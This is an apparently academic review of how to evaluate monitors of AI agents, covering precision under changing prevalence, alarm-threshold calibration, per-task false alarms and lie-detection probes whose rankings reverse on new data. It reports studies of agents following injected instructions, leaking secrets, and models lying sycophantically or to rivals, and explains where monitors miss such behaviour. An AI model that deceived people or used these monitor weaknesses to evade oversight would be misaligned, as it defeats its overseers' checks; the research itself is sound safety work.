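In the benchmark, monitors predict from the early, harmless-looking steps of an agent's plan whether it will end in an unethical act. Gemma3-27B had an F1 of 0.839 on the balanced data but a precision of 0.349 at a prevalence of 8%. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss at most 25% of unethical plans and have a precision of at least 70% at that prevalence. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both conditions. A constant rule can't meet them either, unlike some of the pass marks in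 the previous section, because flagging every plan gives a precision of only 8% and flagging none misses every unethical plan. But a constant rule can match a model's F1 on the balanced data. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.667, exactly what a rule that always answers "unethical" would get.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checks the formula against real outcomes. Its detector labelled sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures as economic announcements, and official calendars showed which labels were right. Across three sets of candidate times, the detector's precision was 100% where all the candidates were announcements, 91% where 82% were, and 18.3% where 10.5% were. Someone who averaged the first two precisions would have expected 95.5% on the third set.

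Bayes' rule predicted a precision of 17.7% using the TPR measured on the third set. A user would not know that TPR in advance, but the TPR from either of the other sets would have given a prediction between 18% and 23%. Every candidate in the first set was a real announcement, so that set could not be used to measure false positives, and any detector that flagged something would have a precision of 100% on it.

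The formula corrects only for the class mix, so it requires label shift, under which TPR and FPR stay fixed. That assumption can fail in citation checking. Most of the models in *HALLMARK* flagged genuine papers far more often when the papers were newer than the models' training data. GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41.1% on papers from 2021 to 2023 to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. At a base rate of 2%, that lowers its precision from 4.0% to 2.5%, even though its TPR also rose.

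TPR and FPR can also change when the references stay the same. Kim and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026 with the same model name, prompt and settings. Its TPR rose from 0.752 to 0.906 and its FPR from 0.072 to 0.154. J improved from 0.68 to 0.75, but precision at 2% prevalence fell from 17.6% to 10.7%. A conference that tracked only balanced accuracy would have recorded an improvement, even though a larger share of the flags sent to its reviewers would have been false. In another test, rewording the prompt changed the FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models stayed in nearly the same order.

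Small errors in the estimated FPR matter more as the event becomes rarer, because nearly every case could then produce a false alarm. Gemini's FPR of 5.0% comes from about 500 genuine references, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.1% to 6.9%. Its precision at 2% prevalence could therefore be from about 12% to 24%.

The stated prevalence is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. An audit by the company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Since most references in those 53 papers were presumably genuine, the share of fabricated references was probably well below 2%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, Opus 4.7's precision would be 2.9%. Publishing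 TPR and FPR, or precision at several prevalences as Kim and colleagues do, lets readers substitute their own prevalence estimate.

### F1, the Matthews correlation and kappa under shift

Several popular metrics include prevalence but are harder to interpret than precision. The table shows their values for the detector from the example above, with TPR fixed at 0.9 and FPR at 0.1.

| Share of positives | 90% | 50% | 8% | 2% |
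|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

F1 keeps falling as positives become rarer. The Matthews correlation and kappa fall when either class is rare, because they treat the two classes alike. For a rule that always predicts the same class, kappa is 0 and the Matthews correlation is undefined, though software usually reports it as 0.

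Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. At a base rate of 2%, the detector flags 11.6% of cases. Flagging that many at random would still match the true labels 86.9% of the time, because most cases would be negative in both. The detector matches them 90% of the time, so it gains 3.1 of the 13.1 points available above chance, and its kappa is 0.24. Collot and colleagues object that this correction is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and that it can push kappa toward zero for a judge that handles the rare class well. The second objection is stronger. Correcting for chance helps expose rules that always give the same answer, but a kappa of 0.24 could come from a good detector of a rare event or a poor detector of a common one.

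A metric can look stable across two test sets because their class mixes are similar. In *HALLMARK*, the difference in prevalence between the two public sets changed no model's Matthews correlation by more than 0.03, but the sets contained similar shares of fabrications, 54.2% and 62.5%. Opus 4.7 scored 0.755 on the first set. With the same TPR and FPR, it would score 0.28 if only 2% of entries were fabrications.

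### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Researchers have also argued for years about whether metrics that cover all thresholds should include prevalence. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR) as the threshold falls. The area under it, AUPRC, is the counterpart of AUROC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. In their example, reducing the positives in a sample of 20 cases from 10 to 5 lowers a classifier's precision from 0.6 to 0.33. The precision-recall plot shows this drop, but the classifier's position on the ROC plot doesn't change. They argue that people tend to read a low FPR on an ROC plot as a sign that positive results are reliable, which is wrong when negatives are plentiful. The AUPRC of a random ranking also changes with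 prevalence, because it equals the share of positives.

Many later papers turned this into a general rule that AUPRC is the better metric for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rule is false. They start by writing both areas as averages over thresholds, with one threshold placed at the score of each positive case:

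AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR/q),

where q is the share of all cases above the threshold. Dividing by q gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where few cases pass. AUROC weights them equally at every threshold.

Correcting one mistake at a time shows the effect most clearly. In a list of 20 cases with two positives, ranked 2nd and 10th, AUROC is 0.75 and AUPRC, calculated as the mean of the precision at each positive, is 0.35.

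| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.750 | 0.350 |
| Positive moves from 2nd to 1st | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| Positive moves from 10th to 9th | 0.778 | 0.361 |

Each correction swaps one positive with the negative just above it, and AUROC rises by the same amount both times. AUPRC rises more than 20 times as much for the swap at the top. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, AUPRC rises more when the corrected mistake has a higher score, whether or not the classes are balanced. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the intended use. AUPRC suits a search for promising drug molecules, where only the top few candidates go on to expensive tests. AUROC suits comparisons with no specific use in mind, and screening for a serious disease, where the most important errors are sick patients with low scores.

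Tuning by AUPRC can also favor one group of cases over another. If positives are much more common in one group, that group tends to fill the top of the ranking, and correcting its mistakes raises AUPRC the most. In simulations with one group 5% positive and the other 1% positive, repeatedly choosing changes that raised AUPRC improved the ranking much more in the 5% group, and in one version made it worse in the 1% group. Choosing changes that raised AUROC improved both groups. On four real datasets the effect was mild and sometimes absent, though it tended to grow with the difference in prevalence between groups. A citation checker tuned by AUPRC might likewise improve mainly in fields where fabrications are common.

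McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeat the general rule. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and 135 of the others cite only papers that don't make the claim. A frequent argument is that AUROC looks too high on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues reply that choosing between models depends on which improvements the metric rewards, not on how high the score is. This answers the argument about choosing models, but Saito and Rehmsmeier's main point still holds. A person deciding whether to rely on a detector's alarms needs to know how often those alarms are right, and AUROC doesn't measure that.

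A detector can have a high AUROC but low precision when positives are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition in which 11 teams built detectors of early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. The competition ranked them by precision at the threshold where they caught 90% of positive images. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. Its precision was 32.0% on the full test set, where 12% of images were positive, and 3.5% when the organisers resampled the images to have 100 negatives for each positive, a ratio they consider realistic. Applying Bayes' rule to the 32.0% figure gives 3.3% at the lower prevalence, so the change in prevalence explains nearly all of the fall.

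Jaspers and colleagues warn that balanced accuracy may also exaggerate a detector's usefulness when positives are rare. The winner's figures, for example, imply an FPR of about 27% and a balanced accuracy of about 82% at that threshold, yet a doctor would see roughly 28 false alarms for each true one.

AUPRC wasn't a dependable substitute, because the team with the highest AUPRC changed with the class mix. The winner led on the full test set, and another team led on the resampled ones. Changing the prevalence alters precision by different amounts at different thresholds, so two systems can swap ranks when precision is averaged across them. Apart from sampling error, prevalence can't change how systems rank on precision at a fixed recall, because the system with the lowest FPR at that recall has the highest precision at every prevalence. The same holds at a fixed FPR, the usual starting point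 for monitors of AI agents, where the system with the highest TPR has the highest precision.

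## Alarm thresholds for monitors of AI agents

The operator of a monitor for AI agents usually starts from a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless cases the monitor may flag. False alarms waste reviewers' time or interrupt useful work, so the budget is usually small. The monitor's detection rate is its TPR at the threshold that keeps to this budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also detect enough at budgets of 5% and 10%. In four settings, none met the standard Gao had set in advance.

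### Four monitors at fixed budgets

The monitors predicted four different things:

- **High-stakes inputs:** whether a text suggests that an interaction could lead to serious harm, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. The data come from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.
- **Refusals:** whether a small language model will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
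- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output, predicted just after the agent reads them.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task, predicted before each action.

In each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two. The table gives results for the combination, with thresholds that should stay within the budget with 95% confidence.

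| | High-stakes inputs | Refusals | AgentDojo | ST-WebAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative calibration cases | 69 | 372 | 100 | 23 |
| AUROC | 0.957 | 0.935 | 0.799 | 0.871 |
| Detected, 5% budget | 64% | 72% | 3% | No threshold |
| Actual false alarms | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0% | No threshold |
| Detected, 10% budget | 74% | 78% | 58% | No threshold |
| Actual false alarms | 2.3% | 9.1% | 20.0% | No threshold |

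Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets. That figure is a judgment, and a monitor that catches 72% could still be useful. The monitors fell short for three different reasons, which are more informative than the shortfall itself: too few calibration cases, too many harmless cases among the highest scores, and harmless test cases that differed from the calibration cases.

### Why a 5% budget needs 59 harmless cases

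Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. A threshold keeps to a 5% budget only if it is at least c. The most cautious threshold that calibration data can supply is the highest score among the harmless cases. It is too low only if every one of those cases scored below c, which has probability 0.95^m for m independent cases. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

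0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The developer therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. A 10% budget needs 29, the same minimum as for the guarantees on answers discussed earlier, and a 1% budget needs 299.

The rule predates language-model monitors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived it for classifiers in general. They also tested the obvious alternative of choosing the threshold that 5% of the harmless calibration cases exceed. With that threshold, the true false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets.

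ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for either false-alarm budget. At 95% confidence, the lowest false-alarm limit that 23 cases can guarantee is about 12%. Gao's procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm and its false-alarm rate is zero. Any rule that never raises an alarm would have the same rate, so Gao reports that the monitor abstained and doesn't count the zero as a success. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use the same minimum number of calibration cases and also call this control of false alarms trivial.

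Having barely enough cases also lowers detection. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest harmless score, which a new harmless case exceeds only 1.7% of the time on average, so much of the 5% false-alarm budget goes unused. This affected the high-stakes monitor, which had 69 calibration cases and raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless test cases. Its 64% detection rate was therefore measured at 0.7% false alarms, not 5%. The looser threshold for the 10% budget gave 2.3% false alarms and 74% detection, so at an actual rate of 5% the monitor would have caught at least 74% of the same test cases. More calibration data could recover some of the lost detection.

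### Harmless cases among the highest scores

More calibration data would help the refusal monitor less. With 372 negative cases, its 5% threshold could be the twelfth-highest score instead of the highest. When Gao dropped the safety margin and set the threshold at the 5% point of the calibration scores, the activation probe's detection rate rose only from 72% to 75%. Too many requests that the model answered had scores as high as those of requests it refused.

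AUROC can hide this problem because false-positive rates below 5% cover only a twentieth of the ROC curve's width. A monitor that catches no positives until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, and all of them from there on, has an AUROC of 0.95. A monitor that scores half of the positives above every harmless case and ranks the other half randomly among the harmless cases has an AUROC of only 0.75, but it catches at least half of the positives at any false-positive rate.

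Gao reports milder examples. For high-stakes inputs, adding the activation probe to the text monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to improve the ranking only at false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. However, Gao ran this test after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

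The most extreme contrast between AUROC and detection comes from AgentDojo, where each case consists of ten attempts at the same task. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 over attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. Gao's main activation probe, which used only the last position in the request, gives a fairer and less surprising comparison because both figures are calculated over cases. It had an AUROC of 0.80 and detected two of the 38. With only 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao's own minimum, detecting none is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

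*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict on much more data. It tests language models that detect unsafe text, or answers that a source document doesn't support. Each model gave its verdict either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The score was the probability the model assigned to the verdict's wording. For a Llama model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it cut the detection rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

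The gain in accuracy came at the default threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe texts. Chegini and colleagues investigated why stricter thresholds worked so badly by interrupting the reasoning after each token and measuring the score. For one harmless request, for a video script about making money with AI tools, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. On average, the scores of safe texts that the model flagged rose steadily during the reasoning.

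Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to scores crowding towards 0 and 1. The damage comes from harmless texts that score higher than many harmful ones, because a threshold strict enough to exclude those harmless texts also excludes the harmful texts below them. Extreme scores alone do no harm, since stretching every score in the same way would leave the ranking unchanged.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked even worse, and on several datasets it detected nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Coarse scores make this likely. If 3% of safe texts share the highest score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, which is above the 1% limit.

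Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning was an effective remedy. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, detected 51.8% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the average. The average also had the highest accuracy. On questions about Covid-19, though, reasoning raised this model's detection rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, apparently because it led to few false positives to begin with. All of these figures use thresholds set on each dataset's test labels, so an operator might not match them.

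### When the harmless cases change

On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% produced rates of 18.7% with the main activation probe and 20.0% with both the text monitor and the combination. The calibration set was large enough, with 100 harmless cases. The activation probe's threshold was the fifth-highest score it gave those cases, so about four of the 75 harmless test cases should have exceeded it, but fourteen did. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, a result at least this bad would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time.

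A change in the base rate alone can't explain the excess, since the false-positive rate stays fixed under label shift. But the harmless test cases came from different user tasks, and the overall rate depends on their mix, as it did with the easy and hard questions in the first section:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …,

where each w is one kind's share of the harmless cases.

The text monitor's threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm budget, flagged two of the 75 harmless cases in Gao's data, or 2.7%. Both involved Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the false-alarm rate was 14.3%. If half of the harmless cases had come from Slack and the rates within each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 7.1%, which is over budget. These figures imply only 14 harmless Slack cases, so the true Slack rate could be from about 2% to 43%.

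Larger samples confirm the effect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless requests from LMSYS, another such collection. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS requests, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat requests. An operator who calibrated on WildChat but served users like those in LMSYS would get two to four times the intended false alarms, even if the number of harmful requests stayed the same.

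Doctors call this kind of variation the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that a test's specificity (1 minus its false-positive rate) depends on which other conditions patients without the disease have. Healthy people may rarely test positive, while people with a similar illness may do so often. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common typically has higher specificity but lower sensitivity where the disease is rarer. The base rate and the mix of cases within each class often change together, so a monitor calibrated on difficult harmless cases could raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use but miss more harmful cases.

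Measuring false alarms separately for different kinds of harmless case makes such changes easier to predict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) distinguishes ordinary prompts from hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Its rule for choosing a threshold weights the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives, because the developers want almost no false alarms on ordinary use but can accept some on borderline requests. This weighting doesn't guarantee a limit on either rate. To guarantee a 5% limit on each with 95% confidence, a developer would need at least 59 independent cases of each kind.

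### From steps to tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor may score every one. If it falsely flags 5% of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of n independent steps is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the alarms are independent, it raises at least one in 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of 20-step tasks. Keeping the rate per task at 5% over ten steps would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. False alarms are rarely independent, however, so the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task. With a 5% rate per step over ten steps, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks set off the monitor at every step, and 50% if no task ever causes two alarms.

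Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured false alarms per call and per episode. In each episode, one AI agent held a secret that its operator had told it to protect, and another agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds. A probe scored each of the first agent's model calls before the call produced any output. The threshold flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 scored calls, so if false alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because alarms clustered in the same episodes.

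The rate per call measures the workload if each alarm sends a single call to a reviewer, but if an alarm stops the agent, the rate per episode is the one to control. Controlling it greatly reduced detection. The original threshold caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, while a threshold strict enough to stop only about one in 20 refusing episodes caught 26% of the leaking episodes. Raghav chose that stricter threshold using the test episodes. A threshold chosen using the probe's training episodes stopped 29% of refusing test episodes, presumably because a probe separates its training cases better than new ones.

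Counting by task also changes the base rate of positives. In Raghav's test data, 38 of 1,825 scored calls (2%) leaked the secret, but those calls came from 38 of 89 episodes (43%). Precision rises as well. Of the calls the probe flagged, 24% were leaks. The probe flagged the leaking call in 31 episodes and at least one call in about 30 episodes where the agent refused, so about half of the episodes with an alarm contained a leak.

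A direct way to control the rate per task is to record the most suspicious score in each harmless task and set the threshold on these maxima, as Gao does and as Sadhuka and colleagues do. The minimum of 59 then applies to independent tasks. Gao's ST-WebAgentBench test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but many came from variants of the same task, so Gao grouped the steps by task template, which left only 28 harmless groups.

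Sadhuka and colleagues applied the method to runs that would end in a wrong answer, so a false alarm means flagging a successful run. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Flagging a run whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 40% produced false alarms on 60% of successful runs. A threshold set on each run's most suspicious score lowered that rate to 12% and detected 36% of failures. The researchers then replaced each step's score with an estimate of how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far was in a failing run than in a successful one. This detected 78% of failures, with false alarms on 31% of successful runs. Some of that gain comes from the higher false-alarm rate, so comparing the two detection rates doesn't show how much combining scores helped.

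Gao's AgentDojo test took the grouping further. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao took one maximum over the safe attempts and another over the unsafe ones. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both kinds of attempt, so each of these counted once as harmless and once as positive. This design suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times without stopping at the first alarm, but most agents attempt a task once, and the results change greatly with the number of attempts.

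| Attempts per case | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an unsafe attempt | 14 of 48 | 31 of 77 | 33 of 81 | 38 of 82 |
| Share of cases | 29% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Text monitor's detection rate, 5% budget | 36% | 19% | 9% | 5% |

The text monitor's detection rate falls from 36% to 5% as the number of attempts rises, although the monitor is the same and Gao recalibrated the threshold each time. But the 36% is only five detections out of 14. Detection at the 10% budget also ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which single attempt from each case was used. The AgentDojo data therefore can't show how well these monitors would work on agents that attempt each task once. The data also cover only one small model and one type of attack.

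### Reporting detection at low false-positive rates

AUROC is still useful for checking whether a score contains any information about the event. To judge whether a monitor is usable, a reader also needs its detection rate at false-positive rates an operator could accept, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. McKenzie and colleagues report both. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, it caught 43% of high-stakes inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The AUROC by itself would not have supported their conclusion that the probe shouldn't act alone where false positives affect users directly, but could serve as a first filter that uses little compute and passes cases to a monitor that uses more.

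Each detection rate should come with the number of independent harmless cases used to measure the false alarm rate. If there are only 200, a single false alarm is already 0.5%, which is too coarse to measure detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate. An evaluation should also state whether it counts steps or tasks, and whether the developer chose the threshold before seeing the test labels. The share of alarms that are real will still depend on how rare harmful events are.

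A monitor can detect most harmful activity even with a low limit on false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over a million labelled passages from records of agents' work and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The 5% limit applies to whole records, so it accounts for the many chances of a false alarm within each one. Detection is counted by passage, however, and a record can contain several harmful passages, so 93.1% is not the share of harmful records the probe would catch.

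## Truth probes that rank backwards on a new dataset

Some probes rank cases backwards on a new dataset, with an AUROC well below 0.5. This is worse than missing most harmful cases at a strict threshold, because a monitor that does that may still rank harmful cases above harmless ones overall. Many of the known examples of backwards ranking are truth probes, which estimate from a language model's activations whether a statement is true or whether the model is being honest. The positive class here is "true" or "honest" unless stated otherwise.

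### What a score below chance rules out

Label shift can't cause a backward ranking, because it leaves AUROC and balanced accuracy unchanged apart from sampling error. It can change plain accuracy, however. A classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.7 is right 78% of the time when 80% of cases are positive, but only 36% of the time when 10% are. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60 in both settings.

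A backward ranking is still informative. Reversing the order of the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.14 separates the classes as well as one with 0.86. If the AUROC is reliably below 0.5, the score must depend on something related to the label in the new data, but in the opposite direction to the one the developer assumed.

That something is often a second feature that correlated with truth in the training data. Suppose a probe combines two signals. One is a noisy truth signal that is right for 70% of statements in any dataset. The other is a cue, such as a familiar phrase, that is right for 90% of the training statements. If the signals are independent within each class, logistic regression weights the cue by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the truth signal by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The cue therefore dominates the ranking, and the truth signal only orders statements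 that have the same cue. The table shows the AUROC on three datasets where the cue is right for different shares of statements.

| | Cue right for 90% | Cue right for 50% | Cue right for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe as trained | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Same probe, sign flipped | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Truth signal alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Flipping the probe's sign improves the result in the last column only because of the cue, since the flipped probe uses the truth signal backwards. Where the cue is uninformative, the flipped probe does worse than the original. Training on equal amounts of data from the first and last settings works better. The cue is then right half the time, so it gets no weight, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.70 on all three datasets.

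### Wording that changes sides

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that large enough language models represent truth linearly, so that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Their mass-mean probes use the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as this direction. They found that probes fitted on one set of statements could work on another.

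In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) checked how much of this transfer could come from wording alone. Garg trained simple classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in each statement, without a language model, and transferred them between datasets the same way as the published probes. True and false statements were about equally common in every dataset, so the accuracies below are also balanced accuracies, and label shift can't explain the low ones.

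| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The classifier in the first row scores 0% because it has learned to associate a high first number with truth. "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four" is true, but "ninety-one is smaller than fifty-four" is false, so the classifier is right about almost every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" one. On the "smaller than" statements, all the true ones fall below its threshold and all the false ones above it, so its AUROC is also 0.

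The 13B model's probe did almost as badly. When balanced accuracy is below 0.5, AUROC can be at most twice the balanced accuracy, so an accuracy of 7% implies an AUROC of 0.14 or less. This probe didn't isolate truth, but it may not have relied on wording either. A probe that responded to the model's own comparison of the two numbers, such as "the first is larger", would reverse in the same way.

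The result for negated cities is less clear. That dataset repeats each city statement with "not" inserted and the label flipped. The 35% comes from a classifier made of small decision trees, which had memorized particular city-country pairs. A linear classifier scored 47%, close to chance. Garg's procedure chose the trees using held-out city statements, but neither classifier had learned anything useful for those statements, so the choice was nearly arbitrary.

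The 70B model's probe scored 37% on the same test, but not necessarily because it memorized city-country pairs. It could have responded to how strongly a city and a country are associated. A strong association suggests that a plain statement is true, but that a negated one is false. The probe's ranking may not be backwards, because 37% accuracy at one threshold is compatible with an AUROC as high as 0.74.

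Garg usually reports how much of the gap between the wording classifier and a perfect score a probe closes. This measure misleads when the wording classifier scores below chance. In the first row, the 70B probe would appear to close 55% of the gap, although it barely beats guessing. Garg therefore compares the raw accuracies in these cases.

The last two rows support Marks and Tegmark's main claim. As in the example above, training on statements with opposite cues stops the probe from relying on either cue, and these probes transferred almost perfectly. Wording classifiers trained on the same data stayed at chance, so the simple wording cues that Garg tested can't explain the transfer, but features that a language model computes from the text still could.

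### When lying is what the prompt calls for

Two studies of lie detection found reversals that depend on the instructions in the prompt. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five ordinary kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as a lie. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

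The definition of a lie accounts for at least part of this reversal. In the expectation-inverted data, the "lies" are literally true. A probe that detected only literal truth would learn from this data to mark true statements as lies, and would score 0 on ordinary truth. If Ying and colleagues had labeled the training data by literal truth instead, the probe's sign would have flipped and it would have scored about 0.72. Probes trained on ordinary truth didn't show the same reversal, scoring about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't mean that the model lacks a shared representation of truth.

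Ying and colleagues could predict these transfers from the probes' weights. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, they calculated

w₁ᵀΣw₂/√(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. A negative correlation goes with an AUROC below 0.5. The fit is close partly because a probe trained on the target data separates its classes almost perfectly, so its scores nearly reproduce the labels. A developer who has no labels from the new dataset can't use this correlation as a warning, because training the second probe requires them.

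von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. They then measured how well existing probes ranked correct answers above the characters' false ones. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. The second test put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another feature:

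- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer.
- **Compliance:** the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for three of the existing probes and the new one that von Klinski and colleagues built.

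| | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine existing probes they tested scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on the compliance test. Training on both plain and negated statements had fixed the wording problem, but the probe in the first row was trained that way and still scored 0.070, so removing one misleading cue evidently doesn't remove others.

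The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so the true answer disobeys the prompt. As von Klinski and colleagues say, its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. Its score of 0.976 with the character's prompt is better evidence, since no characters appeared in its training data. The other probes' very low scores don't predict their performance in ordinary use, where correct answers rarely break the rules so consistently.

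### Two signs from one model

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed why a probe trained only on honest behavior can rank backwards. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained on these cases could be detecting either one, and more ally data would not settle which. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1.

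After Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play this game, the model lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. Because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as much training data, including labelled rival cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the two labels.

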